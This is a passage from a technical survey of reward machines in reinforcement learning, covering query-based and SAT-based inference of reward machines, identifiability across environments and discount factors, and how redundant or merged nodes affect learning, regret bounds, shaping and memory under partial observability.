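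The agent can either maximise the probability α that a single try succeeds or minimise the expected number of steps, including those lost to resets. Rens and colleagues use the second method in their experiments. After k tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. If α is 0.1, the agent needs 22 tries for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

The method fails when α is 0, a case Rens and colleagues don't discuss. The table above requires 21 label sequences, and the five-place map can produce only four of them: a; n; a, b; and n, n. An agent trying to answer the query a, a would reset forever. This doesn't happen in the cube task, where the agent moves on an open 5 × 5 grid and can visit the a and b cells in any order.

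A learner could compute α first and skip the impossible queries, but that would leave gaps in the table. Rows with gaps can only be checked for compatibility with each other, like the prefixes in the search for attainable reward equivalence, so finding a smallest machine becomes NP-hard again, and there may be several smallest machines.

Counterexamples have the same limitation. Rens and colleagues prove that an agent acting uniformly at random finds a counterexample with probability 1 exactly when the hypothesis and the true machine are not equivalent. They define equivalence over all input sequences, and under that definition the result fails on the map. The reset machine and the coffee-then-office machine aren't reward-equivalent, but they differ only after a delivery, which ends the episode, so the agent can never find a counterexample. The result does hold for attainable reward equivalence.

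Any learner that gets its rewards by acting faces this limit. JIRP explores at random instead of asking queries, and it converges to the same class. Queries can speed up convergence, because the learner seeks out the sequences it needs instead of waiting for them to occur. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) describes a reinforcement learner that acts to answer such queries without a model of the environment. The learner was more efficient than recent alternatives in the environments tested. The method assumes that the same sequence of states and actions always earns the same rewards. If rewards are random, the learner has to repeat each query, although Corazza and colleagues showed that an agent that maximises expected return needs only the mean rewards.

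Rens and colleagues also let the agent stop before it has learned the full machine. A domain expert specifies an average reward per step that should be achievable. If the best policy under the current hypothesis has a lower predicted average, the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Otherwise it follows that policy and returns to L* only if the rewards contradict the hypothesis. With probability 1, the agent eventually reaches a hypothesis whose best policy has a predicted average at least as high as the expert's value. Following that policy then either earns the predicted average or produces another counterexample.

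This guarantees a level of reward but not that the agent learns the correct machine. In the treasure hunt, the best possible average reward was 9.884 and the expert's value was 9. A hypothesis that missed the best route but correctly predicted an average of 9.2 would pass, and the agent might never find that route. In the experiments, the agent did learn the correct machines, after about 835 membership queries in the treasure hunt and 850 in the cube task.

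### From action probabilities to a graph

An observer who sees no rewards can still learn something about the reward machine from the agent's actions. The 2025 algorithm of Shehab and colleagues takes the action probabilities of an entropy-regularised agent after every history up to some depth, and returns a reward machine. It relies on the result (their Lemma 1) that two histories ending in the same state lead to different nodes of the machine if the agent's action probabilities differ after them.

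Suppose the five-place map has an extra move from C back to S, labeled n. After the labels n, n, an agent at E has no coffee and should turn back. After a, n, n, n, an agent at E has coffee and should enter the office. The two histories form a *negative example*, a pair that must not end in the same node. This pair rules out every one-node graph. It also rules out the graph of the alternating machine, in which both histories end at x₀, but it allows the graphs of the repeat-delivery and reset machines.

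The algorithm has four steps.

1. It collects all negative examples up to the chosen depth.
2. It searches for a graph with one node, then two, and so on, until some graph separates every pair. A SAT solver does the search. It has a true-or-false variable for each possible edge, "label ℓ leads from node i to node j", and each node must have exactly one edge for each label.
3. It copies the observed action probabilities onto the pairs of state and node.
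4. It looks for rewards that make this policy optimal, which is a problem of *inverse reinforcement learning*, the inference of rewards from behaviour.

The first three steps don't use the transition probabilities or assume that the agent acts optimally. They produce a graph for any agent whose behaviour depends on its state and a finite memory of labels.

The observer must also know how long the histories need to be. If the machine has at most u nodes, the cycle-removal argument shows that histories longer than |S|u² add no information. Shehab and colleagues conclude that, with histories up to this length, the algorithm returns a machine policy-equivalent to the true one.

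### Do suitable rewards always exist?

The proof of that conclusion is missing a step. Shehab and colleagues derive it from two propositions about graphs. The first states that the graph reproduces the observed policy up to the chosen depth, and the second that greater depth doesn't change which graphs qualify. Neither shows that step 4 can succeed with one reward for each node and label.

It can fail, as in the task with the red and green rooms. That task has no negative examples, so the solver accepts a single node, although the rewards need two. Shehab and colleagues note in their appendix that there is generally no guarantee that rewards of this form can induce a given policy.

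One can test whether suitable rewards exist for a graph. The softened Bellman equation requires, for every state s, node u and action m,

λ · ln π(m | s, u) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, m) · [ρ(u, ℓ) + γ · v(s′, u′)] − v(s, u).

The observer knows the left-hand side, the probabilities and the discount. The unknowns are the rewards ρ and the values v, and the equations are linear in both, so the observer can use linear algebra to check whether a solution exists. If none exists, the algorithm can try the next graph of the same size and then move on to larger ones. With this change, the algorithm meets the theorem's guarantee, because the search must succeed by the time it reaches the true machine's graph, which separates all negative examples and has suitable rewards.

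The gap also disappears if each node may output a reward function over steps instead of one number per label. The reward λ · ln π(m | s, u) for taking action m in state s at node u always works. It satisfies the softened Bellman equation with v = 0 everywhere, because the action probabilities add up to 1. Shehab and colleagues note that their procedure also applies to these more general machines, and the theorem holds as stated for them.

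### How deep the policy has to be

In the patrol task, a robot moves on a 4 × 4 grid with four rooms and has to visit them in the order A, B, C, D. It occasionally slips into a neighbouring cell. The true machine has four nodes, so the bound on the depth is 16 · 4² = 256, but a depth of 6 was enough. The solver found six graphs, which differ only in how the three nodes other than the start node are numbered (3! = 6).

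| Task | States | Depth bound | Depth used | Graphs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 256 | 6 | 6, all renamings |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 144 | 9 | renamings only |
| Stacking in the order a, b, c | 60 | 540 | 9 | 2, both renamings |

The hallway task has fewer states than the original patrol, so its bound is smaller, but it needs a deeper policy. The robot now crosses a hallway, labelled H, between rooms. To reach the machine's last node, it must produce at least the label sequence A, H, B, H, C instead of A, B, C, so differences in its behaviour appear later.

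Most of these runs assume that repeating a label has no further effect, which holds when it doesn't matter how long each stage of a task takes. The learner can then shorten histories that contain repeated labels and drop duplicate pairs. In the patrol task, this reduced the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solving time from 7 to 0.8 seconds. Writing the constraints for the solver sped up even more.

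### Demonstrations instead of probabilities

A real observer has finitely many trajectories and must estimate the action probabilities by counting. Two estimates of the same policy will almost always differ slightly, so treating every difference as a negative example would separate histories that belong together.

Shehab and colleagues therefore accept a pair only if the difference is too large to be plausible as chance. Let d be the sum, over all actions, of the absolute differences between the two estimated probabilities. The chance that an estimate from N visits is off by more than d/2 in total is at most

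(2^|A| − 2) · exp(−N · d²/8),

where |A| is the number of actions. The pair counts if these error bounds for the two histories add up to no more than a threshold chosen by the user. With four actions, d = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.05, the observer needs 203 visits to the same state after each history. Long histories rarely recur that often.

In the stacking task, 24 graphs remained after 1,000 trajectories of 20 steps, and four remained after 5,000. These were the true machine and one wrong graph, each in two numberings. The same four remained after 100,000 trajectories, and only the experiment with a million ruled out the wrong graph.

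Some false pairs get through even with a strict threshold. Shehab and colleagues simulated a robot arm that has to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. They divided its positions and speeds into 17.4 million states and recorded a million trajectories. At a threshold of 0.001, the method produced 1,472 negative examples, of which 1.9%, or about 28, were false. These were enough to leave the solver with no solution, because a false pair requires two histories to end in different nodes when they actually end in the same one.

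They then used a weighted version of the solver, which still requires exactly one edge per node and label but only has to separate as many pairs as possible. It found four solutions, two graphs with two numberings each. Using the true machine to remove the false pairs left the same two graphs, so the remaining ambiguity came from missing data, not the errors.

The arm experiment tests only the search for graphs. The demonstrator was a neural network trained to move towards whichever target was active, and the experimenters switched targets by hand, so there was no true reward machine whose numbers the algorithm could have recovered.

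Shehab and colleagues also tested their algorithm on 200 recorded trajectories, each 22 steps long, of thirsty mice in a dark maze with 127 locations. They labelled each location as the water port, the home position or other. With two nodes allowed, the algorithm found a single graph, which matches other researchers' observation that the mice first look for water, then explore or go home after drinking.

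The rewards fitted much less well. About 92% of the estimated action probabilities were 0, which an entropy-regularised agent never produces, so every probability was raised to at least 0.05. The best rewards for the two-node graph gave a policy at a distance of 2.66 from the observed one, compared with 2.97 for a uniformly random policy. Allowing a third node didn't help, and one of the resulting machines had a distance of 2.71. The data support the claim that the mice behave differently before and after drinking, but give little information about how much a mouse values water.

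### When the labels are unknown too

The 2026 algorithm of Shehab and colleagues also infers which states share a label when the observer sees only states and action probabilities. It adds a variable for each pair of state and label, meaning "state s has label ℓ", and the solver must find a labelling and a graph that together separate all negative examples. The depth bound is still |S|u². The paper relies on the earlier method to find rewards.

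On the patrol task, a depth of 9 was enough to recover both the rooms and the machine. The solver found 36 solutions, all renamings, since there are six ways to number the nodes and six ways to name the labels. In a warehouse task, where a robot must alternately pick up and drop off goods while avoiding a danger zone, the solver found 12 solutions, again all renamings.

State histories far outnumber label histories. At depth 9, the patrol task has about 414 million negative examples, which take up almost 25 gigabytes. Even the exhaustive method could pass only a random sample of them to the solver.

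Shehab and colleagues avoid most of this work by choosing which histories to examine. The active version starts with the full policy at a small depth and collects the candidates that fit it. It then looks for pairs of longer histories that end in the same state but that only some candidates, ideally half, send to the same node, while the rest send them to different nodes. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, every candidate that sends them to the same node is wrong.

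The opposite answer eliminates nothing, because an agent may act the same way in one state at two different nodes. The search is therefore slower than repeated halving. In the patrol task, 1,152 candidates remained after depth 6, and halving them five times would have left only the 36 correct ones. The algorithm instead continued to depth 13, examining up to 250 pairs at each new depth.

| Patrol with unknown labels | Exhaustive | Active |
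|---|---|---|
| Depth reached | 9 | 13 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 0.292 million |
| Memory for them | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Mean total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The saving in time is smaller than the saving in memory because solving the starting problem at depth 6 alone took 2,350 seconds.

The active search doesn't always reach the correct set. By depth 13, it had done so in 96.6% of 30 trials when it compared 200 sampled candidates at a time, and in 83.3% when it compared 100. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average. In the warehouse task, the active search with 100 candidates succeeded in all 15 trials by depth 12, while random choice had found no useful constraints by depth 20.

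The search could stop earlier if it tested the remaining candidates for policy equivalence, as Shehab and colleagues suggest, instead of waiting until only renamings are left. To test two candidates, it is enough to explore the reachable combinations of environment state and both machines' nodes, and check that the candidates assign the same action probabilities at each one. If all candidates agree and the true machine is among them, longer histories add no information about the agent's behaviour in that environment.

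### Choosing the environment

An observer who can place the agent in a different environment can learn more. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that some environments reveal strictly more than others. In its example, every reward function that fits the optimal demonstrations in a first environment also fits those in a second, but some that fit the second do not fit the first. A learner taught only in the second may therefore infer a reward function that leads to the wrong behaviour in the first. How much an environment reveals depends on how its possible trajectories differ in the features that determine reward.

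The same happens on the five-place map, where adding a move from C back to S separates the coffee-then-office machine from the coffee-only machine that gives 0.9 for each *a*.

An observer who knows a regularised agent's λ and γ can learn as much from one simple environment as from all endless environments together. In this environment, the agent forever presses any of three buttons, which produce the labels a, b and n. If two machines have the same regularised optimum here, their expected returns differ by the same constant for every policy. For each infinite label sequence, some policy produces exactly that sequence, so the machines' returns also differ by that constant on every infinite sequence. The machines are therefore return-equivalent with c = 1, and so have the same regularised optimum in every endless environment.

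The observer learns even more in a room where the agent can stop. Suppose each label has a second button that produces the label and also ends the episode. If two machines lead to the same behavior, their returns must then differ by the same constant on all finite sequences too, so the observer can also tell when the machine gives its rewards. The two machines' rewards must match after the first step, and only a constant added to the first reward remains unknown. If the observer knows the agent's exact action probabilities after every history, watching the agent in this room is almost as informative as asking for the rewards of any label sequence.

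An ordinary optimal agent reveals only which option is better, so the observer also needs environments with random outcomes. In the earlier choice between a certain a, worth 1, and a gamble on b or n, the gamble becomes better once the probability p of b exceeds 1/2 if b earns 2, or 1/3 if b earns 3. The observer can locate this threshold to within 0.001 in ten environments by setting p to the midpoint of the remaining range each time.

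### Changing the discount

Observing the same agent under a second discount factor can also help distinguish reward machines. The coffee-only machine that gives 0.9 for each a matches the coffee-then-office machine on the map only at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the trip past the coffee machine is worth 0.9 under the first reward machine and 0.5 under the second, so the regularised policies differ.

Two discounts are still not enough to identify every reward machine, because a machine can spread its rewards over several steps so that they cancel at both. Take a machine that gives 0.45 on the first a, −1.4 on the next label, 1 on the label after that, and 0 at all other times. Counted from the first a, its return is

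0.45 − 1.4γ + γ² = (γ − 0.9)(γ − 0.5).

At γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, this machine has a return of 0 on every infinite sequence, like the zero machine, so no endless environment can separate the two. At γ = 0.7, the pattern is worth −0.04, so an agent would avoid a if it could. The machine needs four nodes: one before the first a, one for each of the two steps after it, and one for the rest of the run. The same construction can make a pattern worth 0 at any finite number of discounts, using one more node for each additional discount.

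## When equivalent machines still lead to different learned behaviour

Reward-equivalent machines have the same optimal policies, but that result applies only to agents that have finished learning and can observe the full state of the environment. Two machines with identical rewards can still lead to different behaviour during training, when the agent has limited experience, or when the agent sees only part of the environment and may rely on the machine's nodes as its memory.

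### What redundant nodes cost a learner

Tabular Q-learning, a standard learning method, keeps one value estimate for each combination of state, node and action. After each step, it updates only the estimate for the combination the agent just tried. Redundant nodes therefore split the agent's experience between copies of the same situation.

The five-node version of the coffee-then-office machine records whether a b came too early. On the five-place map, this requires no extra estimates, because an early b ends the episode. But suppose the agent can walk back from the office to E, with the label n, and the episode ends only on delivery. With the door open, the learner then needs 8 estimates for the time before delivery with the three-node machine, and 15 with the five-node machine. If the agent visits the office without coffee, the five-node machine moves from p₀ to p₁, and the agent has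 to learn the way to the coffee machine again.

Toro Icarte and colleagues largely avoid this problem with *counterfactual experience*. The learner knows the machine, so after a step with label ℓ it can compute the reward ρ(u, ℓ) and next node δ(u, ℓ) for every node u, and update its estimates for all of them. An agent that reaches the office without coffee therefore also learns how to get there when it has coffee. Their earlier method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), does the same with a separate value function for each node. When the estimates are stored in a table, the two methods are identical and converge to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

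With counterfactual updates, equivalent nodes that start with equal estimates keep equal estimates, provided all updates after a step use the estimates from before that step. The proof is the same induction that shows their optimal action values are equal. Given the same random draws, the learner therefore chooses the same actions with the five-node machine as with the three-node machine, so the redundant nodes require no extra experience.

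Equivalent nodes still add computing time, since the learner makes one update per node at every step. The argument also fails when QRM uses neural networks. It trains either a separate network for each node or a single network that takes the node as an input, and neither design guarantees that equivalent nodes get the same values.

### When merging nodes removes a useful choice

Toro Icarte and colleagues also test a hierarchical method (HRM), for which merging equivalent nodes can do lasting harm. For each pair of connected nodes, HRM learns a separate skill for moving from one to the other as quickly as possible. A higher-level policy chooses which skill to use next.

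HRM often learns quickly but can settle on a suboptimal policy. In one of the paper's examples, the agent always fetches coffee from the nearest station, even if another station would make the whole trip shorter. Suppose the near station is two steps away and six steps from the office, while the far one is three steps away and one step from the office. Delivery takes eight steps through the near station, for a return of 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, and four through the far one, for a return of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

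If the two stations have different labels, a machine can have separate nodes for "coffee from the near station" and "coffee from the far station". These nodes are reward-equivalent, so minimisation merges them. Before the merge, HRM has a skill for reaching each station, and the higher-level policy can learn to choose the far one. Merging the nodes leaves HRM with only one skill for fetching coffee, which goes to the near station. Further training doesn't change this, even though the agent observes the full state.

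### How regret depends on the number of nodes

Bounds on *regret* give a more precise idea of how much extra nodes can hurt learning. Regret is the reward the best policy would have earned on average over T steps, minus the reward the learner actually collected. *Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that knows the reward machine but not the environment's transition probabilities, and aims for a high average reward per step.

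Let N be the number of environment states, K the number of actions and Q the number of nodes. The *diameter* D of the product is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state-node pair to another by the quickest route. UCRL2, a general-purpose learner that treats the product as an ordinary decision process, has a regret bound over T steps that grows roughly as D · N · Q · √(KT).

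UCRL-RM, the algorithm of Bourel and colleagues, estimates the environment's transition probabilities once for each state and action and uses them at every node. With probability above 1 − 5ε, the regret of one version is at most a constant times

√(c · K · T · (N + log(√T/ε))) + D · √(T · log(√T/ε)).

The quantity c depends on *restricted diameters*. The restricted diameter of a pair (s, u) counts only trips between pairs whose nodes the machine can enter directly from (s, u). Each environment state contributes the square of its largest restricted diameter over all nodes, and c is the sum of these squares. In one example, the nodes form a ring and each label moves the machine one place round it. With 100 nodes and a certain transition probability set to 0.1, the diameter is about 501, but no restricted diameter exceeds about 21.

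The bound for UCRL-RM does not contain Q, but it does contain D, which can still grow with the number of nodes. Suppose the robot that patrols four rooms gets a reward after each lap. The four-node machine is enough, but an eight-node machine could also record whether the robot has completed an even number of laps. The two machines are reward-equivalent, but in the larger product, returning to a particular pair can take almost two laps instead of one, so D roughly doubles. The UCRL2 bound, which contains both D and Q, roughly quadruples.

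UCRL-RM's actual regret does not increase in this example. Its estimates don't depend on the node, so equivalent nodes get equal values whenever it plans. If it breaks ties the same way, it takes the same actions with both machines, and the bound for the four-node machine also applies to the eight-node machine.

Bourel and colleagues also prove that, for some environments and machines, no algorithm can have an expected regret below a constant times √(DNKT). This bound doesn't contain Q either, but it requires D to be at least 6Q, so a machine with more nodes still has a higher bound.

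The learner has more to estimate if it doesn't know the machine's transitions. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, cover machines with unknown and possibly random transitions. One of their bounds grows as

D · √((Q²E + N²K) · T),

where E is the largest number of labels that matter at any one node. With 100 states, four actions and E = 4, going from four nodes to eight raises the square root by only about 0.2%, because the environment has far more to learn about than the machine does. Any increase in D comes on top of that.

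In 2023 experiments, Bourel and colleagues compared two versions of UCRL-RM with three general-purpose learners on patrol tasks with two, three and four nodes. Both versions had clearly lower regret, averaged over 100 or 200 runs. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) also separates learning about the environment from learning about rewards. When its learner was given the reward machine, it needed about a hundredth as many samples as the best published alternatives, and in one case about a thousandth.

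These experiments compare different learners on the same machine. Training the same learner on reward-equivalent machines of different sizes would directly measure how much redundant nodes hinder learning, but no such experiment seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

### The same optimum can be easier or harder to learn

Researchers have tested more thoroughly how the placement of rewards affects training. Toro Icarte and colleagues keep the machine's graph but move the rewards using potentials on its nodes. For each node u, they compute v(u), the best return the machine could give from u if the agent could produce any label it wanted, and set the potential to −v(u).

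In their coffee task, the agent must also avoid breaking decorations. With a discount of 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the agent has coffee and −1 afterwards, so each uneventful step gives 0.09 without coffee and 0.1 with it. The optimal policies don't change, but breaking a decoration without coffee ends the episode and gives 0.9, the same return as wandering forever without coffee.

They tested this shaping on four tasks in the office gridworld, with 60 runs per method, and reported the results mainly as learning curves. Shaping improved ordinary Q-learning and Q-learning with counterfactual experience, but made HRM worse. In a second test, the agent steered a ball in continuous space and had to touch coloured balls in a given order. Shaping made all three neural-network methods worse when one network had to learn ten such tasks.

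Part of the improvement in the gridworld may come from better starting estimates. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping in tabular Q-learning has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial estimates. Toro Icarte and colleagues started every estimate at 2, although no true value in the coffee task exceeds 1. Shaping was therefore equivalent to starting at 1.1 when the agent has no coffee and 1.0 when it does, which left much less overestimation to correct.

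*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) gives a controlled, quantitative comparison of three reward schemes for the same task. An agent has to find and follow an invisible path across a grid. Stepping off the path sends it back to the start, so it must remember which steps were safe. The basic version gives a reward of 1 for success. The *penalty* version also subtracts 1/128 for each step off the path, and the *distractor* version adds a tiny reward for re-entering known cells. According to the paper, neither change affects the optimal policy.

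They trained five kinds of neural network with memory for 20 million steps each, with ten runs per combination. The table shows the share of test episodes that succeeded late in training. In the last column, the agent also received a bonus for unfamiliar observations.

| Network | Success reward only | With penalty | With distractor | With penalty and novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
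| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

With the penalty, every network stopped succeeding. An agent that doesn't yet know the path gets penalties for exploring and almost never reaches the reward, so it learns to stay put. The novelty bonus fixed this, even though it isn't a potential difference and so isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

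Frequent rewards helped when they matched what the agent had to remember. A reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path raised RetNet's success rate from 0.16 to 0.75 without any novelty bonus. The distractor reward was designed to be about as frequent, but it lowered the success rate of every network.

### Nodes as memory

Equivalent machines can lead to different learned behaviour, even after unlimited training, if the agent sees only part of the state. Suppose an agent walks past a lamp that is red or green with equal probability. It then enters a room where it can no longer see the lamp, and opens one of two doors. The prize is behind the left door if the lamp was red and behind the right door if it was green. Passing the lamp gives the label "red" or "green", entering the room gives the label n, and opening a door gives one of four labels, which record the chosen door and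 whether the prize was there.

Two machines give a reward of 1 for finding the prize and 0 for everything else:

- The *one-node machine* has no memory.
- The *lamp machine* moves to node z₁ on "red" and to z₂ on "green", and stays where it is on every other label. It starts at z₁.

The two machines are reward-equivalent, and minimising the lamp machine gives the one-node machine. But suppose the agent chooses its actions using only its current observation and the current node. With the lamp machine, it can always find the prize by opening the left door at z₁ and the right door at z₂, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. With the one-node machine, it cannot tell in the room which colour the lamp was, so any policy finds the prize half the time, for an expected return of 0.405.

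This is consistent with the result that reward-equivalent machines give every policy over label histories the same expected return. An agent that stores the label "red" in its own memory gets a return of 0.81 with either machine. Merging the nodes doesn't change the rewards, but it removes the only memory available to an agent that has none of its own.

Counterfactual experience can also remove this memory. If the agent opens the left door at z₁ and finds the prize, the method also records that the prize would have been behind the left door at z₂, which is false. If the agent tries both doors equally often, the estimated chance of a prize behind each door approaches one half at both nodes, so the agent can no longer use the lamp's colour.

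### Learning a machine that predicts the environment

A learner that looks for the smallest machine consistent with the rewards, as JIRP does, would choose the one-node machine in the lamp task. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) therefore looks for a machine whose nodes help predict what happens next.

They illustrate this with a task in which pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie, and it sees only the room it is in. Three machines give these rewards:

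- A one-node machine gives the right rewards but no useful memory.
- A three-node machine is enough for an optimal policy. After pressing the button, the agent checks the blue room, then goes to the green room if it found no cookie.
- A four-node machine records whether there is no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room or a cookie in the blue room.

The four-node machine is *perfect*, which means that the current observation o, node u and action m predict the next observation o′ and reward r as well as the full history does:

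Pr(o′, r | history, m) = Pr(o′, r | o, u, m).

With a perfect machine, the best policy based on the observation and node does as well as any policy that uses the full history. If the agent can reach only finitely many *belief states* (probability distributions over hidden states, inferred from its history), a perfect machine exists, given suitable labels. A machine can also allow an optimal policy without being perfect, as the three-node cookie machine does.

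Estimating all these probabilities would be expensive, so Toro Icarte and colleagues use a simpler objective based on which labels are possible. For each node u and current label ℓ, let N(u, ℓ) be the set of labels that ever came next in the recorded episodes. They look for the machine that minimises

Σ log |N(u_t, ℓ_t)|,

summed over all steps of all episodes, with a fixed limit on the number of nodes. A small set means that the node and label narrow down what can happen next.

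In the lamp task, four labels can follow n at the one-node machine's node, but only two can follow n at each node of the lamp machine. The total per episode is log 8 ≈ 2.08 for the one-node machine and log 4 ≈ 1.39 for the lamp machine, so the objective favours the lamp machine. The objective includes neither rewards nor a penalty for extra nodes below the limit. The method fills in the rewards afterwards with the average observed for each node and label.

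With unlimited data from an agent that keeps trying every action, every perfect machine within the node limit minimises this objective, but a machine that minimises it need not be perfect. If the labels in the lamp task recorded only whether the agent found the prize, and not which door it opened, the same two labels would follow n at every node of both machines, so the objective would rate the machines equally. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a similar example, in which a button switches off a hidden force that pushes the agent downwards. The button changes how likely each label is but not which labels are possible, so the objective can fail to reflect the button's importance.

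They use the same sets to limit the errors from counterfactual experience. The learner updates a node only if the observed label has occurred there after the same current label. This prevents the false update at z₂ with the detailed door labels, but not with labels that record only the prize.

They tested the method, called LRM, in three environments where the agent saw only its current room and its moves failed 5% of the time. The machines could have up to ten nodes.

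| Environment | What the agent has to remember | Result with LRM |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie | Whether there is a cookie, and where | Optimal policy |
| Symbol | Which symbol it must find, and in which room | Close to optimal |
| Two keys | Where the keys for two doors are | Much better policies with QRM than without it |

The comparison methods, which also received the labels, were three learners with recurrent networks (A3C, ACER and PPO) and one that received the last ten observations. All did better than random, but none made much progress, even though the plots favoured them by showing their best performance across runs and only the median for LRM. However, these methods date from 2016 and 2017, and more recent networks differed greatly from one another in the invisible-path experiments. The results therefore don't show that current networks would fail too.

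### Which nodes one can safely merge

Whether minimisation preserves the best possible return depends on what the agent's policy can use.

| The policy uses | Which nodes one can merge |
|---|---|
| The full state and the node | Reward-equivalent nodes |
| The observation and the full label history | Reward-equivalent nodes |
| The observation and the node | Nodes of a perfect machine with the same predictions |
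| Skills for moving between nodes, as in HRM | No general rule |

In the first two cases, if the agent will stay in one known environment, the merged machine only needs to give the right rewards on sequences that can occur there.

The third case needs a stricter condition. Two nodes make the same predictions if, for every action and every observation that can occur at both, they give the same probabilities for the next observation and reward. All nodes in a merged group must make the same predictions, and each label must take them to nodes that also share a group. The merged machine is then also perfect, so it still allows an optimal policy. The lamp machine's two nodes fail this test because opening the left door at z₁ always reveals the prize and at z₂ never does.

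Moving rewards with potentials is safe in the first three cases if the graph stays the same and any final potential is 0, because every policy's return still changes by the same amount. The canonical form for return equivalence also merges nodes, which can remove memory that an agent with partial observations needs.

An agent with a recurrent network can in principle store the label history itself, so merging reward-equivalent nodes doesn't lower its best possible return. But the network has to learn what to remember. Malegaonkar and colleagues call a reward *structurally sparse* if a reward machine can reproduce the expected return without storing the history the task requires. The one-node machine in the lamp task is an example. It rewards the agent for finding the prize, but not directly for remembering the lamp's colour.
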